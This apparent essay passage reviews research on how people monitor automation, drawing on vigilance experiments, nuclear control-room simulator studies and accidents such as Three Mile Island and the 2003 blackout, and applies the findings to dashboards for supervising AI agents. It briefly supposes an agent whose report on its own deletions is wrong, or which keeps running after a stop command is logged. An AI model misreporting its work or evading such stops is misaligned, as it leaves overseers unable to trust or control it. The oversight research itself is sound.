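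The people whose software missed seven faults per block had more reason to check than the group whose software varied in reliability and missed four or five on average, yet they caught fewer. It therefore seems unlikely that both groups were checking at the best rate. But the experimenters counted key presses, not glances, so they did not measure checking directly. People who can see that reliability is changing may also be right to check more than the average alone would justify.

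Later researchers measured where people looked. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft but failed to flag one. Controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it, but the study didn't establish how often controllers should have looked.

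*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, came closer to a standard for how much checking is enough. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and the students tended to open fewer than that. So people do check too little to catch every wrong diagnosis. Whether they should check more is still open, because verifying everything takes time that is sometimes better spent elsewhere.

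Eye movements alone cannot settle the matter, because people sometimes look at contradictory evidence and then disregard it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found that some participants showed automation bias even after checking, following a wrong diagnosis after opening all the readings they needed to reject it. People also do not always look away when a machine takes over. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe earlier findings on drivers as mixed, although some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

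### Taking over when the automation fails

After noticing a failure, the operator has to work out what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task. Participants were helped by an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, which later failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness suffered less when people kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lower awareness was the shift from actively working through the problem to passively following the program.

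This supports Bainbridge's claim about awareness but doesn't test her claim about lost skill.

A short period of automation may do little harm to people's performance when they take the task back. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, hand it to the software for ten and take it back for ten, four times over. Performance was not significantly worse after they took the task back, but each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss. The researchers also programmed the software to behave slightly oddly at times while it was in control, for example by letting the target drift. Participants later reported 25% to 50% of these oddities, depending on the task.

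*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked systems by their degree of automation. This degree rises when software takes over later stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out actions, and when it does more of the work within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell somewhat, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once software went from analysing information to selecting actions.

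AI agents are well past that point. They can still be worth using, depending on how often they fail and how much harm each failure does. Suppose a highly automated system saves an hour of work every day, but each failure wastes 100 more hours than it would have with a less automated one. The highly automated system is worth having if it fails less than once in 100 days. The difficulty is that an employer sees the saved hour every day but may see no failures for months.

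An operator must also decide to stop relying on a failing system. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let an aid sort characters into letters and numbers for them. A third of the pilots kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. Only 35% of students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but that share didn't drop after the aid failed.

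### Alarms that are sometimes false

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it), and identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Alarms can therefore cause the opposite problem from the one in the flight simulation, where quiet, reliable software led people to rely on it too much.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested how people respond to unreliable alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Alarms interrupted participants while they worked on a main task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Most of the others answered either nearly all alarms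 or nearly none.

Matching, or answering the same share of alarms as are true, is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, the operator cannot tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If she answers every alarm, she is right 75% of the time. If she answers a random 75%, she is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. More generally, suppose a share *p* of alarms is true, ignoring a true alarm causes a loss of *L*, and answering any alarm causes a loss of *c*. She should then answer all of them if *pL* > *c* and none if *pL* < *c*.

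In the earlier example of a night with 200 alarms, 10 of them real, an operator who matched her response rate to the share of real alarms would answer 10 alarms and catch an average of 0.5 real problems. That share, 5%, is well below the 25% that Bliss and his colleagues tested, so the example illustrates the danger rather than predicting what she would do. She would also do better than chance if she could tell from a quick look which alarms deserved attention.

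Missed problems affect operators differently from false alarms. Researchers call it compliance when an operator responds to an alarm and reliance when she assumes that silence means all is well. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that misses mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more, possibly because a false alarm is obvious and people often never learn of a miss. But a monitor that stays silent may let the worst failures through even if it leaves the operator's habits intact, so these results don't show that designers should prefer misses.

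Wickens and Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) combined results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a system's state or alert people to problems, to estimate how reliable an aid must be to improve performance. A line fitted to the results put the threshold at about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it, so they must have kept using an aid they should have ignored.

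The 70% figure is an average across different tasks, so designers should not treat it as a pass mark. It is particularly misleading for rare harms. The first monitor in the earlier base-rate example classified about 99% of runs correctly, yet nearly all its alarms were false.

### How unlike a real post the experiments were

The flight simulation lasted two hours in total, and its software missed between 12 and 42 faults per hour. Even the clock test had a signal every couple of minutes. By contrast, the company in the base-rate example had ten harmful tasks in a whole day, and a well-run plant may go months without a serious fault.

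This difference probably makes the laboratory results too optimistic about detection. In vigilance experiments, people detect a larger share of signals and respond faster when signals are frequent. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even with software that was 99% to 100% reliable. But they had tested nothing above 87.5%, so this extrapolation could be wrong.

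Other differences suggest that real operators might do better than the participants in these experiments. Many participants were students with a few minutes' or hours' training and nothing at stake. Real operators know their systems and may have colleagues to ask. Faults in a real plant or computer system rarely disappear after ten seconds. They tend to get worse, which gives the operator more chances to notice them, although each later chance leaves less time to act. Experienced staff may do better or worse for reasons that these experiments cannot reveal, and researchers have studied them separately in simulators.

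People also differ in how well they monitor automation, which averages don't show. Gawron describes an experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation before monitoring a system. Those who scored high for potential complacency did worse at monitoring and at a manual tracking task, and were more prone to boredom. Such a questionnaire might help employers choose operators, but a correlation in 40 students is weak evidence for that.

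### What helped, and for how long

Rest is the simplest remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline Mackworth found. A dashboard can provide feedback only if someone later establishes what happened, which is much easier for a planted fault than for a real one that nobody noticed.

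Briefly handing the task back to operators also improved their monitoring. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise automated gauges while doing other tasks over three half-hour sessions. All groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of the software's failures than people who had never taken over. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it is unknown how long the improvement would have lasted.

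The researchers compared two rules for when to hand the task back to operators. One returned it to everybody at a fixed time, and the other returned it only to people who were monitoring badly. Both rules worked. The rule based on performance spares good operators an interruption, but it requires continuously measuring how well each person monitors. For AI agents, handing back control might mean the operator does some of the agent's tasks herself. This is practical for fixing bugs but much less practical for work nobody could do by hand at the agent's speed.

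Seeing an aid fail changes behaviour more than being warned that it can. Bahner and her co-authors told all their participants that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, but let only some of them see it fail during training. Those who had seen failures then checked more of the readings, though not all of them. The training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis later.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several related studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals were rare for both groups. An employer could therefore plant errors only during training, which might ease Bainbridge's worry about trust, and still get some of the benefit on the job. Extended practice can also make detection nearly effortless. In one experiment, people who had trained for several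 hundred trials on targets they could learn to recognise automatically performed steadily throughout the watch.

Varying the software's reliability produced the largest gains in the flight simulation, but it is the hardest remedy to copy because no company would deliberately make its software miss more faults in alternate ten-minute periods. Planted faults could give operators a similar experience without real harm, provided that they look like real ones. Otherwise, operators may learn to recognise the planted faults and get better only at finding those.

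## Simulator studies with professional control-room crews

Nuclear operators regularly practise handling faults in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room and calculate how the plant would respond to everything the crew does. Researchers also use these simulators to test new displays and automation on licensed crews, who have experience that most participants in laboratory experiments lack.

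### How a simulator study works

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of display for a boiling water reactor. The six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, came from a plant identical to the simulated one. They trained for six hours on the first day, then worked through three scenarios on each of the next two days.

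Each scenario began with five to ten minutes without alarms, which let the researchers see what the crew noticed unprompted. They then paused the simulator and asked the crew about workload. The first alarm sounded within a minute of the restart, and the crew usually spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the scenarios, and in the other three the crew had to work out what to do.

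Before the study, experts on the plant listed what they wanted a crew to do in each scenario. One expert then watched each crew and scored each item from 0 to 3. For example, a crew might earn 3 points for spotting a rising pressure before the alarm and 1 point for spotting it afterwards. The crew's score was the average across items. Lau and colleagues warn that these scores are only useful for comparisons, so they can show that one display works better than another but not that either is good enough. The expert could presumably see which display the crew was using, which could have biased the scores.

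Researchers can measure situation awareness by pausing the simulator to question operators or by asking operators to rate their own awareness. The two methods sometimes give different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which extra information about an automated system improved people's answers but not their self-ratings. The paper suggests that self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

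Licensed crews are hard to recruit, so most studies include few of them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three experiments with methods designed for novices and then checked the results with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* (2026) also used a full-scope simulator, but its participants were 21 graduate students, who, as the paper acknowledges, do not represent licensed crews.

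### More automation without the expected loss

The earlier meta-analysis linked more automation to better routine performance but larger losses when the automation failed. Its authors call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether existing human performance data could guide the design of complex workplaces.

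Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in an experiment with licensed crews. The crews carried out test procedures on a reactor's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system, and a valve then failed to close. If the effect applied, crews with more automation should have had less situation awareness and handled the failure worse. Instead, their situation awareness scores were higher, and they showed no significant loss in handling the failure. The expected reduction in workload did not appear either.

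Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, for example when it recommends a wrong step. In the simulator study, a valve stuck but the computerised procedures kept working. There is no reason to expect better support to make people worse at handling a stuck valve, and it might well make them better.

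They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the pattern the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight. Because the study did not measure routine performance, it could not test the tradeoff between routine benefits and losses when automation fails.

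Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in handling the failure. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is roughly 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference across crews, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Sample size doesn't explain the higher awareness scores, though, so the dispute about those scores depends on what the measure captured.

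The objection that something other than the automation failed seems decisive against the claim that the lumberjack effect doesn't apply to professionals. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and consider the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning's results still suggest that working automation does not cause a very large loss when something else fails.

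People who supervise AI agents can face either kind of failure. If an agent deletes the wrong records while an independent dashboard works correctly, the agent is like the valve and the dashboard is like the computerised procedures. If the operator instead relies on the agent's own report that the deletions were correct, her source of support has failed too, and the simulator study offers no reassurance about that case.

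### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Designers often respond to the out-of-the-loop problem by making automation transparent, so that operators can see what it is doing and why. Skraaning and Jamieson tested this approach with licensed crews in three full-scope simulator experiments, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019).

The first two experiments covered automation, such as controllers and protective functions, that controls individual parts of the plant. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the new interface showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, gave details on separate displays and used spoken messages to report what the automation was doing. With this interface, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work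 less complex.

Self-rated situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the system reported what had failed but not why. It improved in the second, where spoken messages also gave the reason. Because operators rated themselves, the explanations may have made them more confident without making them more aware. The performance results do not rely on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the plant from cold while the crew monitored it and intervened if the agent was interrupted. The new displays showed the agent's current step, upcoming actions, past activity and any alerts. Without them, operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the state of the plant. The displays made no difference to workload, situation awareness or goal achievement, and crews using them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less.

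Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. But the first two experiments also included some separate displays, and the third differed in its automation and in the operators' role, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit. The result still matters for the design of AI agent dashboards, because a detailed activity feed can leave the operator better informed about what the agent is doing but less likely to notice its effects, such as changes to a database.

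Operators don't need to see every automatic action. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction. Drivers would gain little from watching it work. Hiding automatic actions makes sense for a simple function that rarely goes wrong, but is much harder to justify for an agent with broad permissions.

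### Seventeen experiments on transparency

In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical settings. About half were military, and only the paper by Skraaning and Jamieson was nuclear. Twelve used people who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The papers reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

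The results varied by role:

| Role | Experiments | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | Several found better decisions about which proposals to accept, and none found worse ones. Effects on speed were mixed. |
| Supervise and take over when necessary | 5 | Most results were favourable, but the plant-wide agent was an exception. |
| Monitor only | 6 | Only one measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. |

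The experiments that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. One that found no effect compared a robot that explained what it saw and what it was doing with one that also explained what it was trying to avoid. Two studies found higher workload. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other, the increase probably came from having more text to read. In the remaining results, workload either fell or didn't change.

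Transparency most clearly helps people who have a specific proposal to judge. This suggests that an approval request should include the agent's reasons and relevant facts, as long as they are accurate. The evidence is weakest for people who only watch, the role closest to monitoring a dashboard. Participants in those experiments didn't have to intervene, so the results provide little evidence about whether transparency would help an operator who had to.

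Inconsistent designs may explain some of the null results. Eight of the experiments used a framework that divides information into three levels: what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had interpreted these levels differently, sometimes within one interface, and concluded that the evidence did not yet validate the framework. Since the review, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues have reported an experiment with 34 ship's navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. More transparency about a collision-avoidance system improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload.

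### Displays that show physical constraints

Transparency displays show how the automation works, whereas ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, focuses on the system being controlled. Designers work out the plant's purpose and the physical laws it must obey, then draw those relationships on the screen so that operators can see when something violates them. This is meant to help even with faults that nobody predicted, because an unexpected leak still obeys the conservation of mass.

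For example, suppose a tank's water level is steady at 5 metres. Water enters at 103 kilograms per second and leaves through the outlet at 100. Both flows are normally between 95 and 105, so neither reading looks wrong. But any water that enters has to leave or accumulate:

unexplained loss = inflow − measured outflow − increase in stored water per second

= 103 − 100 − 0 = 3 kilograms per second.

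Almost 11 tonnes of water are disappearing every hour. An ecological display could draw the two flows as bars and join their tops with a line that slopes when the flows differ. This would also reveal the leak in the earlier example of a tank with an automatic refill valve. The display doesn't need a new sensor because it compares existing readings.

Inaccurate sensors limit the method. If each flow meter can be off by 2 kilograms per second, the readings could differ by up to 4 without any leak. The operator would then have to check the meters or watch the level before deciding whether there is a leak.

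Lau and colleagues compared ecological displays with computerised versions of the plant's original panels and with improved panels that had small trend graphs. All three conditions used the same alarms. Ecological displays raised scores before the first alarm when the fault was outside the plant's procedures. Differences were negligible in all other situations, including after the alarm, when the theory had predicted the displays would help people solve unfamiliar problems.

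The statistical interaction behind this finding explained 12% of the variation in scores, after adjusting for workload. Each combination of display, fault type and phase had only six scores, one per crew, and the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant. The benefit appeared where it matters most for timely intervention, but it needs replication. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008), Burns and colleagues reported a similar benefit on two measures of situation awareness from the same experiment, mainly before the alarm in scenarios without procedures. The agreement between measures is encouraging, but it isn't a replication because the crews and scenarios were the same.

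Some AI tasks have constraints that a display could show. When an agent removes true duplicates from a customer list, the number of distinct customers should not change. A dashboard could count the different combinations of name and date of birth before and after the cleanup. If the agent had removed records of different people with similar names, the count would fall and reveal the silent failure from the first example. Typing errors would cause some false differences, just as inaccurate meters do. But somebody has to find the right constraint for each task, and many tasks, such as writing a fair summary, don't have one that software can easily calculate.

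### What good operators do in real control rooms

In a simulator, crews know that something will probably go wrong. For *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns instead observed operators during normal work at nuclear plants. The operators' main difficulty was picking out what mattered from many changes and alarms, most of which were harmless, rather than spotting a faint signal on a quiet display, as in Mackworth's clock test.

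The operators dealt with this by changing what their displays showed. They adjusted alarm limits so that an alarm would go off when a reading reached a value they cared about. They also created reminders, for instance by leaving the door of a chart recorder open to mark a reading that needed attention. Knowing which maintenance and tests were under way helped them interpret the displays, because a strange reading might be expected during a test but worrying an hour after it ended.

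These observations show that monitoring can be skilled, active work, and they suggest that the passive watcher in the vigilance experiments is a poor model for an experienced operator. They don't show how many faults operators' strategies catch. Some strategies also carry risks. For example, an operator who moves an alarm limit to stop a nuisance alarm might silence a real one later, especially if the next shift doesn't know about the change.

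An AI dashboard can support similar habits by letting operators set temporary alerts, pin a reading or leave notes for the next shift. Keeping them informed about ongoing work is harder. The night operator can only recognise an unusual burst of deletions if she knows which of her forty agents should be deleting anything, so a list of each agent's current task and permitted changes might help her more than another measure of overall activity.

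Regulators have turned research on control rooms into design guidance. The US nuclear regulator first issued NUREG-0700 in 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident, and its reviewers use the current version to assess displays, alarms, controls and automation. Following good design rules doesn't guarantee that a crew will catch a fault, so the companion guidance, NUREG-0711, also calls for tests in which crews use the complete design in realistic scenarios.

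### Which advantages carry over to AI

Nuclear crews supervise a plant with well-understood physics. Someone supervising an AI model usually has no comparable theory of how it will behave, although she may understand the database or accounts it is working on. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators of opaque AI might aim for "attainable comprehension", a simplified rationale for the system's decisions rather than a full understanding of how it works. Such a rationale is a much weaker basis for diagnosis than a mass balance, because it may omit the actual cause of an error.

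Training is easier to arrange, in principle. Control-room operators train for years, and the crews in Lau's study came from a plant identical to the simulated one. Few people who supervise AI agents have anything similar, but software is often cheaper to simulate than a reactor. A company could run its agents on a copy of its systems, introduce realistic faults and let operators practise as often as they like. But a new version of the model may fail in different ways, so some of that experience can become outdated within months.

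For familiar problems, companies can also write and rehearse procedures such as pausing an agent, withdrawing its access or restoring a backup. An operator can then limit the damage without understanding the model's internal reasoning. She still needs to know whether pausing is safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving data may leave both copies incomplete. Problems that the procedures don't cover are harder, and nuclear crews have colleagues with different expertise to help with them. An employer can provide such colleagues for AI operators too, but the night operator in the example is alone and needs someone else's permission even to pause an agent.

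In many nuclear processes, the crew has minutes to think, as in the scenarios that lasted half an hour or more after the first alarm. An AI agent that emails one customer per second would send 1,800 messages in half an hour. Its operator has as much time as a nuclear crew only if the company slows the agent down or holds its messages for review.

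## Accident investigations in which operators had a display

Unlike simulator crews, operators in real accidents were working an ordinary shift. Investigators can often reconstruct what the operators' displays showed and compare it with what was actually happening.

### Three Mile Island: a light wired to the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979 (Kemeny, 1979, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). John Kemeny, who chaired the official inquiry, called the fault that started the accident "extremely small and unimportant".

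A pump that supplied water to the plant's cooling system failed. Pressure in the reactor then rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically 8 seconds later (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*). The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The control room had a light for this valve, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. Those included hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building and falling coolant pressure, according to the news site BTW Media.

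The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, also misled the operators. It was rising even though the reactor was losing water through the open valve on top of the tank. Operators had learned to keep the tank from filling completely, so they cut the emergency water supply, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core then lost its water cover and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the supply. They intervened early and deliberately, but made the accident worse because they misunderstood the problem.

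More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The operators did find one fault fairly quickly, taking eight minutes to notice and open closed valves that were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. According to the commission's report, quoted in Physics Today, a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

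A sensor for the relief valve's actual position would probably have helped a great deal. A "stop command sent" entry in an AI agent's log has the same weakness as the light, because the agent may still be running.

### Milford Haven: an alarm every few seconds

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later the plant exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that one control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not get out. The liquid eventually overfilled part of the flare system, which burns off excess gas, and a pipe there broke.

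According to the full investigation report, 275 alarms went off in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, judge it and respond. Standards on alarm rates came after events like this one.

The alarm flood came late, however. The operators had hours beforehand to work out why liquid was building up, but their screens divided the plant into separate pictures, and HSE found that these did not give the necessary overview. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A display that compared the liquid entering and leaving each vessel, like the mass balance in the leaking-tank example, could have revealed the shut valve despite the false reading, whereas more alarms would only have made the last 11 minutes worse. HSE's full report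 recommended overviews with such mass balances where appropriate.

### The 2003 blackout: silence from a stalled program

Operators may assume that all is well when their control room is quiet. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, did so for more than an hour after their alarm software stopped working. The following timeline comes from the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

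| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but no major FirstEnergy line has failed | The last valid alarm arrives, then the software stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring company, AEP, phones about the line, and the operator says he has seen nothing |
| 14:54 | | The backup alarm server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
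| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the uncontrolled cascade begins | |

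After the alarms failed, the rest of the system kept collecting mostly accurate data. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the grid by paging through their screens, although this would have been slow. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. Charts on the control-room wall went flat because the computer behind them had locked up, and the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed.

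The IT staff knew that servers had failed because the servers paged them automatically. They restarted the main one at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and the operators had not yet told them that the alarms had stopped.

Meanwhile, other people kept phoning with evidence of trouble, but the operators checked their own screens and believed those instead. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier fault, the operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. This is a form of automation bias in which people treat the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing is wrong. The way the work was organised made this worse, because operators worked on opposite sides of a hall, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely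 shared clues. A single call about one line is easy to dismiss, but several calls about different places would have been harder to ignore if one person had known about them all.

The operators had about 40 minutes to act, from the first lasting line failure at 15:05 until 15:46. By then, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought that even this might have come too late. A cut of 1,500 megawatts was about an eighth of the demand FirstEnergy was serving at 15:00. The company could disconnect few customers remotely, so most of the cuts would have required sending people out. Recognising the emergency at 15:45 left almost no time for the cuts to take effect.

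More detailed readings of line loads would have done little to help operators predict the failures. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. FirstEnergy's control room also lacked the kind of wall map of major lines that many others had, and the report suggests that a map might have shown where lines were out.

The regional coordinator, MISO, had more information but still missed the first failure. It received alarms when circuit breakers opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. The software it used to test what would happen if another line failed was out of service for most of the afternoon. An analyst had fixed a fault but forgotten to turn the automatic schedule back on before going to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and turned the schedule back on, but the software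 didn't work until 15:41 because a failed line in southern Ohio was marked as working in its model of the grid.

### Knight Capital: warnings in an inbox

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician updating the router in the summer of 2012 failed to copy new code to one of its servers, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function that couldn't tell when an order was complete.

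On 1 August, an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error before the market opened at 9:30, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The first arrived at about 8:01, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss. But KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* reports that the emails "were not alerts" and that nobody acted on them.

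According to the SEC, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in the 45 minutes after the market opened, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is almost 1,500 orders per second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Staff noticed the problem soon after trading began, because a large position was building up in one account. The tool they used to watch positions did not show each account's limit or raise automatic alerts, so the SEC faulted it for relying entirely on human monitoring. Staff still had to find the cause, and their first attempts to fix the problem failed. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, which made the problem worse because the old function started running there too.

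Undoing the update was the wrong response at Knight because the fault lay in the one server that had not been updated, though undoing the latest change is often sensible when software breaks just after an update. An operator who restores an earlier version of an AI agent could make the same mistake if that version contains the fault. At Knight, a limit that automatically blocked further orders would have contained the loss while people looked for the cause.

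Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings, so no court tested the SEC's judgement of which controls were inadequate. The order is still good evidence for the sequence of events.

### Tempe: an alert a fifth of a second before impact

One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

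The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it did not correctly predict her path. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily. The alert to the driver sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anybody to react.

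The driver spent much of the approach looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the collision. She told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's screen, but the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. It also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

In this case the driver's most useful source of information was the road, and a richer screen inside the car might have drawn the driver's eyes away from it even without a phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber, the driver's employer, for reducing the number of people in each car from two to one and for rarely reviewing recordings of its drivers, although it could have done so. Laboratory research had long shown that people monitor reliable automation poorly, so Uber had reason to expect lapses and to design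 for them.

### Where each chain broke

For each case, the table shows which of the five steps of intervention failed first, which failed afterwards, and the likely effect of adding information to the display.

| Case | First failure | Later failures | Would more on the screen have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Diagnose | Decide: operators cut the emergency water | Yes, if it showed the valve's actual position |
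| Milford Haven | Diagnose | Decide: staff kept the unit running | Yes, if it compared flows in and out |
| 2003 blackout | Notice | Take effect: too little time to cut demand | Yes, if it showed that the alarms had stopped or which lines were out |
| Knight Capital | Notice | Diagnose, then act: one fix spread the fault | Hardly, since 97 emails had already gone unheeded |
| Tempe | Notice | Take effect: the alert came too late | No, since the driver wasn't watching |

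Classifying the failures takes some judgement. The operators at Three Mile Island did not notice that the valve was open, but they knew within seconds that something was wrong, so the failure belongs under diagnosis. Knight appears under "notice" because its staff missed the emails sent before the market opened. Judged only from the opening, they noticed the problem quickly but failed to diagnose the fault, which would put Knight under diagnosis too.

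In the accidents where more information would have helped, the operators lacked a specific fact about the state of the system, and the display misled them about it. It either showed the command sent to a component instead of the component's actual position, or gave no warning because the alarm wasn't working. At Knight and in Tempe, the information existed but did not reach anyone who was ready to act on it. Those operators needed a signal that interrupted them early enough, or an automatic response that didn't depend on them.

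### The same stuck valve, caught in twenty minutes

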